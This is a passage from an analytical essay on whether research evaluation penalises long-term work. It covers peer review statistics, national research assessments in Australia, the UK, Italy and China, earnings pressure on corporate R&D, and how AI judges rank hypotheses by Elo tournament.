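One way round this is to start with the manuscripts that journals received. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. The journals' judgements were informative on the whole. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, and lower reviewer scores also went with fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without review.

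Such journals accept so few papers that they could have missed all 14 by chance. If they had picked one in 15 of the 808 articles at random, they would have missed all 14 about 38% of the time (14/15 to the power of 14). The result is therefore good evidence that editors couldn't reliably spot the very best papers, but weak evidence that they were biased against them. Citations also measure popularity rather than truth, and may come slowly to novel work. And since every manuscript reported completed research, the study can't show how reviewers treat promises about the distant future.

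The Spanish physicist Juan Miguel Campanario started with successful research and looked for signs that it had met resistance. For a 1996 article he read 205 commentaries by scientists who had written some of the most cited papers ever published, and found that 22, or about 11%, mentioned difficulty or resistance in doing or publishing the work. In 2009 he described 24 future Nobel laureates who had met resistance from editors or referees over the discoveries that later won them the prize. Great work clearly does get rejected sometimes. But to know whether great papers meet more resistance than ordinary ones, he would have needed the same figure for ordinary papers, which journals reject all the time but whose authors aren't asked for commentaries.

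### A thousand long shots

We can learn little from a list of unjust rejections. Suppose reviewers consider 1,000 long shots, 10 of which would turn out to be breakthroughs, and they reject 80% of the breakthroughs and 95% of the rest.

| | Breakthroughs | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 2 | 49.5 | 51.5 |
| Rejected | 8 | 940.5 | 948.5 |

Breakthroughs make up 1% of the proposals but 3.9% of the funded projects, so the reviewers did nearly four times as well as chance. They still rejected eight breakthroughs, which was most of them. If all eight teams carried on anyway and succeeded, those eight mistakes would become famous, and the other 940 rejections would get no attention.

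If the reviewers had drawn the same number of winners at random, they would have rejected 9.5 of the 10 breakthroughs on average. Outsiders would struggle to tell a funder with eight famous mistakes from one with nine or ten, although only the first funder's reviewers did much better than chance. Even perfect reviewers would have had to reject five breakthroughs if the budget had covered only five projects.

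The eight mistakes also don't show that the funder should have been more generous. There is one breakthrough for every 119 rejected projects. If the failures are worth nothing and the funder can't tell the rejected projects apart, funding more of them is worthwhile only if a breakthrough is worth more than 119 times what a project costs. Something like the COVID-19 vaccines plainly would be, but a theory that improves batteries a little might not.

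### The record a funder would need

To find out whether a panel marks down long-term work too heavily, a funder would have to keep every proposal, including the rejected ones, with its scores and the reviewers' reasons. It would also have to record, when each proposal is submitted, how soon the team expects results and how anyone would recognise them. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that people can identify breakthroughs only afterwards, and that neither novelty nor risk is necessary or sufficient for one. Anyone who decides afterwards which proposals were visionary will be strongly influenced by knowing which ideas succeeded.

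The funder could then compare long-term and short-term projects that had received the same score. If the long-term ones turned out to be worth more on average, the panel had been scoring them too low, and if less, too high. This comparison has to include rejected projects, many of which never go ahead. Following only the ones that found money elsewhere would skew the sample towards applicants with Karikó's persistence or a colleague like Weissman. So the funder would have to pay for some of the rejected projects itself, chosen at random.

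If breakthroughs are as rare as in the example, the funder would have to pay for about 350 rejected projects to have a 95% chance of including at least one. It could learn sooner from early tests like the crystal prediction, provided that projects that pass them tend to produce larger benefits later. For projects with a fifteen-year horizon, a funder that began keeping such a record now could make the full comparison in 2041.

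## How national research assessments changed what researchers do

National research assessments judge finished work, so assessors don't have to guess what a theory will be worth in fifteen years. But researchers know the rules in advance and can plan their next project around them. Assessments have clearly changed how researchers publish and cite. Whether they have changed which problems researchers choose is much less certain, because the best-known studies counted papers and citations, not the projects researchers gave up.

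### How finished work turns into money

Australia used a formula, which *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* (Butler, 2004) describes in detail. From 1995 the government divided part of its research money for universities according to their outside research income, research students and publications. By 2002 publications determined 10% of the funding in the main schemes, or about A$89 million. The government divided this among 26,877 publication units, counting an article as one and a book as five. Each article therefore earned its university about A$3,300, whichever peer-reviewed journal it appeared in.

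Publications were still a small part of the formula. In 1996 research income had a weight of 82.5% in the largest scheme, so universities earned most of that scheme's money by winning grants and contracts. Any biases the grant panels had therefore also affected how the formula divided the money.

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which replaced an exercise that began in 1986, relies on panels. In the 2021 round, academics read the work each department chose to submit and graded it on a scale of up to four stars. These outputs made up 60% of the result, benefits outside universities 25%, and the research environment 15%. In England, four-star work then earned four times as much funding as three-star work, and anything below three stars earned nothing. Some panels could look at citation counts, but none could use a journal's rank.

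Departments submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per researcher over seven years, and no more than five from anyone. A researcher therefore gained nothing by publishing dozens of papers, and a slow project that led to one excellent paper could do well.

But the grades stop at four stars, which puts long shots at a disadvantage. In the earlier example, project A has an 80% chance of producing something worth 10, and project B has a 2% chance of producing something worth 1,000. If success earns A three stars and B four, and failure earns nothing, the department has more reason to choose A. When three-star work brings in 1 unit of money and four-star work brings in 4, A brings in 0.8 units on average and B brings in 0.08. The department therefore gets a tenth as much from B as from A, even though B is worth two and a half times as much to everyone else on average.

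The part of the REF that rewards benefits outside academia makes up for some of this. Case studies in 2021 could draw on research from as far back as 2000, so a theory that took fifteen years to reach a factory could still earn credit. But the department would have to support the theorists in the meantime without knowing whether their work would ever earn credit.

### More papers in lesser journals

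Butler sorted the journals in a large index into four groups by how often other papers cited their articles. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28% in the most cited group, 15% in the second and 55% in the third, and it doubled in the least cited group. During the 1980s, their share had grown only in the third group.

Hospitals and government laboratories, which the formula didn't cover, showed no similar change. New universities accounted for less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. This is good evidence that universities responded to the money.

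The evidence that quality suffered is weaker. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 wealthy countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. But universities began reporting their publications only in 1993, and the counts entered the formula two years later, so the fall came too early for the formula to explain it. The gap between Australia and the ninth country did keep widening afterwards.

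In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and rejected Butler's conclusion. They found that Australian research had improved in quality as well as quantity, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compares the two claims and asks how both could have come from the same case.

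Some of the disagreement could come from whether analysts look at total citations or the average per paper. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in leading journals, with 10 citations each, and 20 in minor ones, with 1 each. If the number of papers in leading journals rises by 28% and the number in minor ones doubles, total citations rise from 1,020 to 1,320, while the average per paper falls from 8.5 to 7.9. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because van den Besselaar and colleagues think quality rose too.

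Norway's formula pays more for better papers. Researchers who compared it with another country's concluded that Norway's worked better, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that their own evidence contradicts this.

Even if Butler is right about quality, a paper in a minor journal doesn't necessarily come from a short project. Researchers might have published results that they would once have left unpublished, or divided one study into two papers. Neither requires anyone to abandon a theory that takes fifteen years to develop, though writing extra papers leaves less time for other work.

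### Citing for promotion

Italy used citations to decide who could become a professor. Under a 2010 reform, candidates for associate or full professorships must first win national accreditation. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) describes the three measures used in the sciences: a candidate's number of articles, number of citations, and h-index (the largest number h such that h of the candidate's papers have at least h citations each). At first, candidates generally had to beat the median professor of the rank they wanted on at least two of these. A committee of five then judged those who passed. Candidates' citations of their own work counted in full.

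Baccini and colleagues measured the share of citations to Italian papers that came from papers with at least one Italian author. It rose from 20.6% in 2000 to 30.7% in 2016. Until about 2009 it grew in step with the figures for Britain, France and Germany. Between 2008 and 2016 it rose by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 4.0 across 11 wealthy countries, and Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields. Baccini and colleagues think Italian researchers cited themselves more and formed "citation clubs", whose members cite one another.

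Their measure can't distinguish a citation club from colleagues who find each other's work useful. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, looked at individuals instead. Among more than 15,000 Italian professors, self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the reform, after adjusting for factors such as the number of papers and co-authors. The size of the rise depended on how much a professor stood to gain. Abramo and colleagues note that this needn't be cheating, since a professor who used to leave out relevant earlier work may simply have become more careful. But padding does seem to benefit professors, because by an estimate the paper cites, each extra self-citation brings in about three more citations from other people within five years.

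Baccini and colleagues consider another explanation, that Italian researchers had moved to narrower topics, where there were fewer papers by others to cite. They find this implausible because the move would have had to happen suddenly, in nearly every field, and only in Italy. But the promotion rules were introduced just as suddenly and widely, and only in Italy, so they could also have led researchers to narrow their work. That would matter more than padded reference lists because the research itself would have changed. Abramo and colleagues adjusted for how specialised each professor was, so narrowing can't account for all of the rise they found, but their adjustment doesn't show whether the rules made professors specialise more.

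### Cash for papers

Chinese universities paid researchers directly for publishing papers. For *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities. One paper in a journal covered by Web of Science, a large international index, could earn its author from $30 to $165,000. By 2016 the average reward for a paper in Nature or Science was $43,783, while the average professor's salary was about $8,600 a year.

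Between 2004 and 2009, a professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of all the rewards the university paid. The papers reported new crystal structures that his laboratory kept finding. According to Quan and colleagues, he worked this way because it earned the bonus sooner than long-term research would have. The payment rule seems to have shaped both his research and how he published it. But this is a single case, and Quan and colleagues didn't test whether the rewards changed what researchers did in general.

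Some universities saw the problem and began to pay for prestige instead of volume. Under its 2010 policy, Zhejiang University paid $600 for a paper in PLOS One, a journal that publishes a great many papers. Under its 2015 policy, it paid nothing for a PLOS One paper and had raised its reward for a paper in Nature or Science from $30,000 to $45,000.

Prizes like these might encourage ambition, but they don't compensate researchers for the extra years an ambitious project can take. At the 2016 averages, a researcher who published one PLOS One paper a year would collect $4,920 in five years. A five-year project aimed only at Nature or Science would need an 11% chance of success to match that on average, and a fifteen-year project would need a 34% chance to match fifteen years of PLOS One papers.

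In February 2020 two Chinese ministries told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers and to rely more on peer review. The immediate cause was public anger that scientists had published early findings about the new coronavirus in international journals instead of Chinese ones. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, report that some universities replaced the cash with points, which they converted into salary at the end of the year. Sixteen provinces issued their own documents, but none proposed an alternative to the old index. Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, though many of these must have been in progress before the rules changed.

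Two decades of rewarding publication don't seem to have prevented bold research in China. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) finds that growth in the country's output shows no sign of slowing, and that its production of disruptive research is converging on Western levels. That convergence might have been faster under different rules. Chinese spending on research and development also grew more than thirtyfold between 1995 and 2013, which would offset much of the effect of bad incentives.

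### Citations arrive late for unusual work

Assessments that count citations usually wait two or three years for them to accumulate. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, show that this puts novel research at a disadvantage. They followed more than a million articles published in 2001 for 14 years. As in their study of the ERC, they looked for new pairs of journals among an article's references, and they treated the article as more novel if the two journals had little in common. Only 11% of articles had any new pair. Articles in the top 1% of their field by this measure counted as highly novel.

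Citations to highly novel papers varied 15% more, and these papers had 40% higher odds of eventually being among the most cited 1% in their field. (If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so nearly all still fall outside the top 1%.) But in the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1%. They became more likely only from the fourth year, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles, was 18% lower than for comparable papers. An assessor who relied on early citations or the journal's rank would mark down the papers most likely to become very highly cited.

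Other researchers have found short citation windows adequate. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) followed Italian papers from 2001 for up to eight years and concluded that two or three years is generally enough, although citations build up more slowly in mathematics, engineering and earth science. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes earlier work that found delayed recognition too rare to affect the indicators much.

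Both sides can be right, because if one paper in a hundred is highly novel, a measure could rank every such paper wrongly and still rank the other ninety-nine well. So a short window may be good enough for comparing large universities, but it is a poor way to judge one person who specialises in unusual work.

Waiting longer would reduce the bias but would make the assessment out of date. An exercise held in 2026 that allowed nine years for citations could not include anything published after 2017. Assessors could also look at different readers. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers did best outside their own field. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that patents cited novel biomedical papers sooner than they cited other papers, perhaps because the novel ones covered less crowded topics.

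If the theorists need ten years to produce anything worth publishing, they will have no citations to count during that time, however long the citation window is.

### More papers from less ground

Researchers can now use AI to produce more of what assessments count. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Bisht and colleagues cite, analyses 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI had 3.02 times the output of those who did not, and the gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers had been similar.

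Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics. They used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely the points spread in samples of papers that used AI and samples of papers that didn't. The spread was 4.63% smaller for the papers that used AI.

This is a difference between two groups of papers, though people often describe it as science narrowing over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by clustering together. They could narrow it in future if they became common and replaced more varied work.

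Hao and colleagues found that AI use followed the supply of data and was almost unrelated to funding priorities. This supports Bisht and colleagues' view that the tools themselves draw scientists towards measurable problems. But an assessment based on papers and citations would reward scientists for choosing those problems.

### What assessment was meant to fix

Governments introduced these systems partly to find out what universities were doing with public money. They also wanted something cheaper than peer review, which takes up a lot of senior researchers' time. (The saving is not guaranteed. Butler quotes an Australian university that spent more on collecting and checking its publication data than it earned from them.)

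Another aim was to weaken patronage. Italy's reform was meant to stop mediocre candidates from becoming professors. According to Shu and colleagues, many Chinese researchers thought counting indexed papers was fairer than peer review, in which seniority and personal connections mattered too much. An unknown chemist with ten good papers can point to them regardless of what the head of department thinks. This can also protect unconventional researchers, who often lack powerful friends.

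The drawback is that everyone has to keep showing recent results. Franzoni and Veugelers argue that demands for accountability, combined with short-term metrics, have pushed the whole system towards quick results. They cite studies in which researchers did more novel work after they got permanent jobs. In Japan, universities' own block funding paid for creative work that combined several fields more often than competitive grants did. Australia and the UK distribute block funding through assessment. When that funding depends on recent performance, a university has less reason to spend it on people who may have no results for years.

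### Attempts at reform

The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions not to judge individual papers by their journal's impact factor. The hundreds of members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), which started in 2022, go further and promise to base assessment mainly on expert judgement, using numbers only in support. Plans for the UK's next REF, due in 2029, give less weight to outputs than in 2021 and more to the environment in which people work.

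So far there is very little evidence that these reforms change what researchers do. Since 2022 the Swiss National Science Foundation has asked applicants for a short account of their work and a few selected results instead of a full list of publications. Franzoni and Veugelers are hopeful about this approach but know of no evidence yet that it works. *Beyond the Binary* (2025) argues that DORA and similar declarations have left the deeper problems of assessment unsolved. The Chinese points system shows that universities can obey a new rule while keeping the old incentive.

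It may be too early to tell, since nobody could have finished a fifteen-year project under rules that began in 2022. Researchers could find out much sooner whether people under the new rules are starting longer projects than before. They should also check whether patronage has returned, because most of these reforms again rely on the expert judgement that metrics were introduced to limit.

### What a panel can ask

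Australia's formula paid the same for a major discovery in Nature as for a minor result in an obscure journal, and scientists had no way to argue that one mattered more. A REF panel could read the theory of ion transport and give it four stars even if nobody had cited it. The worst effects in Australia and China are therefore evidence about counting, and they give little support to critics of judging research by argument. If anything, they are a reason to use argument.

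A REF panel also has an easier job than a panel that awards grants. It can check whether a finished theory is original and rigorous, whereas a grant panel has only the theorists' word that they will produce one. Reviewers might therefore refuse to fund work on a theory that they would admire once it was finished.

Even when the work is finished, a panel can correct a misleading count only if it sees the work. Italy's thresholds removed most candidates with low counts before the committee saw them. British departments choose what to submit, and a nervous department might pick papers from famous journals even though panels must ignore where a paper appeared. Baccini and colleagues conclude from the Italian case that using indicators at all changes how researchers behave, even when experts make the final decision.

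Argument can also lead to the use of counts. In 1999 the Australian government proposed to drop publications from the funding formula because counting them seemed to have raised the volume of research at the expense of its quality. It kept the counts after the vice-chancellors, who run the universities, replied that publications were the only quality measure that met all the requirements for a national funding system. Over half of their universities received more than the standard 10% of their allocation through publications, and one received more than 40%.

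## Do quarterly earnings targets cut corporate research?

British universities go years between assessments, but public companies in the United States have to report their earnings every three months. Before each report, analysts forecast the company's earnings, and the financial press compares the result with their forecasts. Research spending lowers earnings immediately, while its benefits may take years to appear. Companies seem to cut some research to meet these forecasts, but the best estimate is that this slows economic growth only slightly, and shareholders may not be worse off.

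### How research gets cut when nobody is fooled

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who want a high share price may inflate earnings even if this can't fool investors for long. Many economists used to dismiss the worry about earnings targets, arguing that managers had no reason to inflate earnings because investors would soon see through it.

In Stein's model, part of a company's earnings lasts from year to year and part is luck. Investors see only the total, so when earnings rise they reasonably assume that some of the rise will last and pay more for the shares. A manager can raise this year's earnings by dropping an investment that investors can't see, but doing so lowers next year's earnings by a larger amount. The manager cares about today's share price because she may sell some of her shares, the company may need to issue new ones, or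 a takeover could force her to sell.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million a year if it made every worthwhile investment, and investors require a return of 10%. Each year the manager can secretly cancel a $10 million project that would bring in $13 million the following year. That $13 million is worth $11.8 million today, so cancelling the project makes the company poorer. But it also adds $10 million to this year's earnings, and investors treat half of any surprise in earnings as permanent. They therefore expect another $5 million every year, which adds $50 million to the company's market value.

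Now suppose the manager sells 5% of her shares this year and keeps the rest. For simplicity, assume she starts with all the company's shares. If she cancels, she gains $10 million in earnings and $2.5 million on the shares she sells, for a total of $12.5 million. She cancels because this is more than the $11.2 million she loses, which is 95% of $11.8 million.

Investors know that managers do this, and they allow for it. Each year the company gains $10 million from the latest cancellation and loses $13 million from the previous one, so it reports $97 million. Investors correctly work out that its underlying earnings are $100 million. If the manager stopped cancelling projects, the company would still lose $13 million from the previous cancellation and would report only $87 million that year. Investors would assume she had cancelled a project as usual, estimate underlying earnings at $90 million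 and value the company $50 million lower. They would discover their mistake later, but she would already have sold some shares at the lower price. She therefore keeps cancelling projects, and the company loses $3 million a year even though investors estimate its underlying earnings correctly.

Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each gains by not cooperating. Everyone would be better off if the manager promised to stop and investors believed her. But once they believed her, she could profit by breaking the promise.

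More generally, let r be the return investors require, π the fraction of her shares the manager sells, and α the fraction of an earnings surprise that investors treat as permanent. For each dollar she invests, the manager wants to get back at least this much a year later:

[(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × (1 + πα/r)

In the example this is (1.1/0.95) × 1.25, or about $1.45. She turns down hidden investments that return less than 45%, although 10% would be enough for the company. If she sold no shares, the figure would fall to $1.10 and the problem would disappear. Surveys cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* find that companies demand returns higher than their cost of capital, though they could have other reasons.

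The investment must be hard to see. Stein notes that companies report research spending separately, which should make it harder to cut unnoticed than, say, customer service or low prices meant to win loyal customers. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, found that companies that just met profit forecasts raised their markups by 0.8% more than companies that just missed. Investors who see a research budget still can't easily tell which projects a company has dropped from it. (Every investment in the model pays off after a year, so applying it to a fifteen-year theory is an extension.)

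### What executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, about 10% of those they approached. They asked what a company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss its earnings target. Among executives of public companies, 80% said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% said it would alter accounting assumptions.

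The executives also considered a project with a return of 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet the analysts' forecast, but at 59% if the project would make it miss. If the company was going to miss by 50 cents a share anyway, the chance was 52%. If executives cared only about reaching the target, they should have been more willing to invest once it was out of reach. They seem to dislike any fall in earnings, which fits Stein's model, where no particular target matters.

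The executives' reasons also fit the model. They believe investors assume that most companies could find the money to avoid missing a forecast by a cent or two, and so suspect deeper trouble at a company that doesn't. In the survey, 60% agreed that outsiders might infer hidden problems from a miss.

But executives at private companies, which have no daily share price to protect, were slightly more likely than those at public companies to say they would cut discretionary spending (86%) or delay a project (59%). The survey included only 46 private companies, and they may face pressure from lenders or owners, but their answers suggest that the stock market isn't the only reason executives cut spending to hit a target. The question about discretionary spending also grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so an executive who would cut only maintenance could have said yes.

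### Companies that just reach their targets

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared companies whose profits landed just above analysts' forecasts with those that landed just below, using about 11,000 yearly records from around 1,500 American public companies between 1990 and 2018. Many more companies land just above than just below, which suggests that some take steps to meet the forecasts.

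Research spending grew by 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met their earnings forecasts than at those that just missed them. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Under American accounting rules, a company subtracts research spending from profits immediately but spreads the cost of a factory over many years, so cutting research raises this year's profits far more than cutting the same amount from factory spending. Creative accounting probably can't explain the research gap, because growth in new patents over the next four years was also lower, by 23%, at the companies that just met their forecasts. American companies can cut research quickly because materials, equipment and facilities make up about 40% of their research budgets.

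Managers have reason to worry about missing earnings forecasts. Terry found that chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that just met their forecasts received 3.6% more in total pay than those at companies that just missed, and were less likely to leave the following year.

Terry doesn't treat these differences as the effect of meeting a target, because some companies may have met the target by cutting research. The comparison could also understate the problem, because some companies cut research but have bad luck and miss anyway, so their cuts are counted in the group that missed.

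Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, identifies cause and effect more cleanly by using mergers of brokerage firms. The mergers changed which analysts covered some companies, which shifted forecasts for reasons unrelated to the companies. Earnings followed the forecasts one for one, but through accruals, the accounting entries that determine when income and costs count. Executives may therefore rely on accounting more than they told Graham and colleagues, who surveyed them soon after the Enron fraud. If so, companies could meet many targets without cutting research.

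### What it costs

To estimate how much short-term pressure slows the whole economy, Terry built a model and adjusted it until its simulated companies resembled real ones. In the model, American growth without this pressure would be 0.047 percentage points a year higher, rising from 2% to about 2.05%. After fifteen years the economy would be about 0.7% larger. Alternative versions of the model gave increases of between 0.018 and 0.06 points, and a 2017 draft had estimated 0.1, so the estimate is sensitive to the model's design.

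Yet in the same model, pressure to meet earnings targets raises the average company's value by about 1.25%. Terry assumes that managers enjoy running large research programmes, for the prestige or the power, and would spend too much on them without that pressure. Shareholders gain when spending is restrained, but society loses because other companies could have built on the research that was cut.

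This result is not very surprising. Boards in the model choose the amount of pressure that maximises the company's value, so pressure could never have lowered it. In Stein's model, the pressure comes from the stock market and does lower the company's value. We can't tell from the bunching just above forecasts which account is right, because both predict that managers will inflate earnings.

### Shareholders who trade quickly

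If shareholders create the pressure to cut research, its strength should depend on who they are. Bushee (1999), in *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, studied companies whose earnings had fallen by an amount they could make up by cutting research. Managers were less likely to cut it when institutions such as pension funds owned more of the company. They were significantly more likely to cut it when a very large share belonged to institutions that traded often and bought stocks that had recently risen.

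McConnell and Wahal (1998), in *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?*, likewise found more research spending at companies with more institutional shareholders. So professional investors don't generally seem to cause cuts in research. Fast traders may also choose companies that were already likely to cut research, in which case the traders wouldn't be the cause.

Later work suggests that some investors do make mistakes. Bushee's *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?* reports that near-term earnings had too much influence on share prices at companies with many short-term institutional owners, and that a trader could have profited from the error. Such mispricing would add to the effect Stein described, which can occur even when investors make no mistakes.

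### Cancer drugs that take longer to prove

None of these studies shows whether companies cut their longest projects first. Cancer research offers better evidence about that. A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show fairly quickly whether a drug extends life, because many of them would die soon without it. Trials of drugs to treat early-stage cancer or prevent cancer take much longer.

Budish, Roin and Williams found in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015) that private companies invest less in treatments that need long trials. Patient survival is about as clear a measure as research can have, so the problem here is the long wait for results rather than any difficulty in measuring them.

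But even a perfectly patient company has a reason to avoid long trials. A patent lasts for a fixed term, and companies usually apply for one before trials begin. If the term is 20 years, a drug that spends 5 years in trials can have 15 years of protected sales, while an otherwise similar drug that spends 15 years in trials can have only 5. Budish and colleagues name both short-termism and the patent term as possible causes.

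Long trials could also attract less money because the drugs they test are less promising. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the public sector is more willing to invest in these long projects, which counts against that explanation. But public funders may be supporting these projects because companies don't.

The choice between longer patents and less frequent earnings reports depends on whether patent length or earnings pressure is responsible. Budish and colleagues also consider letting trials measure earlier signs of success instead of survival. This would shorten the wait, but it would replace the outcome patients care about with a proxy.

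### The case that the harm is overstated

The economist Michael Jensen argued that pressure from investors stops managers from spending shareholders' money on pet projects, and that managers' complaints about it are self-serving. He pointed out that investors valued biotechnology companies such as Genentech highly even while the companies were making losses. Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce new investments. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that shareholders don't have to wait for a project to pay off, because if the share price rises when the project starts, even someone who sells the next day benefits.

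Stein had answers to the first two pieces of evidence. Investors learn little from a young company's losses about a product it hasn't yet developed, so they put little weight on them, and its managers gain little by inflating earnings. They learn much more from an established company's earnings. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke about start-ups, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A rise in the share price when a company announces a project doesn't show that its managers accept enough projects. If they reject everything that returns less than 45%, any project they announce must be very good, and the share price should rise.

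Start-ups may still offset some of the damage by doing research that older companies drop. When Terry let companies without public shareholders do part of the research, the estimated loss of growth fell from 4.7 to 3.9 hundredths of a point. Older companies can also pay smaller ones to do research for them. Analog Devices, an American chip maker, began doing this in 1980, when the smaller companies' losses didn't count against its own earnings. An accounting change in 1985 made them count, and its investments in these companies fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. The drop looks like the effect of earnings pressure, although the company's own research spending, which also reduced earnings, kept growing quickly.

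More recently, the economist Steven Kaplan has pointed out that people have been making this complaint since around 1980. If companies had neglected the future all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, and they haven't. The law professor Mark Roe adds that American companies' spending on research has grown. These are good reasons to doubt that earnings pressure has crippled corporate research, but weaker evidence against a loss as small as the one Terry estimates, which would be hard to notice in national totals. Companies could also have moved money from long projects to short ones while their total spending grew.

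### Would fewer reports help?

In May 2026 the SEC (2026), the American stock market regulator, proposed letting public companies report every six months instead of every three. Its leaders hoped this would reduce short-termism and costs, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026).

Investor groups objected that shareholders would know less, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counted more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), though people who write to a regulator aren't a representative sample of investors. The change was still only a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors,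 and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported several professors' view that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

Past changes in how often companies had to report give mixed evidence. Arthur Kraft and colleagues found that American companies invested less in fixed assets as they moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, but the study didn't measure research spending. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014, and Suresh Nallareddy and colleagues found no clear change in investment when the requirement began or ended. Those statements could be brief and didn't need full accounts, so the British rule was a weaker test of quarterly reporting.

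Stein's model gives a reason to expect only modest benefits from reporting earnings every six months instead of every three. A $10 million cut in research is smaller relative to six months' earnings than to three months', but investors with fewer reports would read more into each one. Companies could also keep announcing quarterly earnings voluntarily. A team working on a fifteen-year theory would still face 30 reports, instead of 60, before it had results.

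### When a judge can see only early results

The same problem can arise even when funders are fair. Suppose a funder reviews teams of theorists after three years and decides which should continue. A team that works only on the theory of ion transport will have written about three papers. If it spends six months on some easy measurements instead, it will have five. The funder knows that nearly every team does this, so it treats five papers as average, and a team with only three looks weak. Teams therefore lose six months of work on theory, even though the funder has no prejudice against theory and understands what they are doing.

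If debaters learn to propose measurable projects because the judge slightly prefers them, a judge without that preference would remove their reason to do so. Stein's model describes a different problem, which a wiser judge wouldn't solve. The funder would have to find out how teams really spend their time, give early papers less weight, or commit to funding teams through early failure. Each of these has a drawback if Jensen is right that people who escape scrutiny sometimes waste the money.

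The model fits renewals and promotions better than first applications, because a panel reading a proposal can see how the team plans to divide its time. It also implies a problem with early tests. When an early result reveals more about a team's ability, a sensible judge gives it more weight, so the team gains more by inflating it. Asking theorists to predict the conductivity of a simple crystal is safer than counting their papers, because they can do little to get the prediction right except improve the theory.

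## What AI judges and AI debates reward in a research proposal

AI systems already choose between research ideas by argument. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test and runs a tournament to decide which ones to recommend. A tournament can turn a judge's slight preference into a strong one, so AI judges' preferences matter. In the experiments so far, AI judges tend to be too impressed by ambitious-sounding ideas and too easily satisfied by weak plans, which isn't what critics of judging research by argument would predict. But these experiments hardly cover research that takes many years to produce results.

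### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a research goal from a scientist in ordinary language and divides the work among several AI agents. The agents run on the same language model with different instructions. One writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third ranks them by comparing two at a time. For hypotheses near the top, the ranking agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability before it picks a winner. It compares lower-ranked hypotheses more quickly. Unlike in the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, nobody has trained two rival systems to win these debates.

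The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In the usual version of Elo, if hypothesis A has a rating of R_A and hypothesis B has a rating of R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one result can move a rating. With a K of 32, which is common in chess, the winner of a match between two new hypotheses rises to 1216 and the loser falls to 1184. A new hypothesis that beat one rated 1400 would gain 24 points, because its expected score was only 0.24.

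The formula doesn't take into account whether a hypothesis is true. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system produces the ratings itself, without any independent check. Repeating a comparison averages out the judge's random errors but not its preference for one kind of project. Suppose the judge picks a measurable project over an equally good but less measurable one in 60% of matches. Their ratings will settle about 70 points apart. The measurable project has an 85% chance of winning most of 25 matches between the two, and a 98% chance of winning most of 101.

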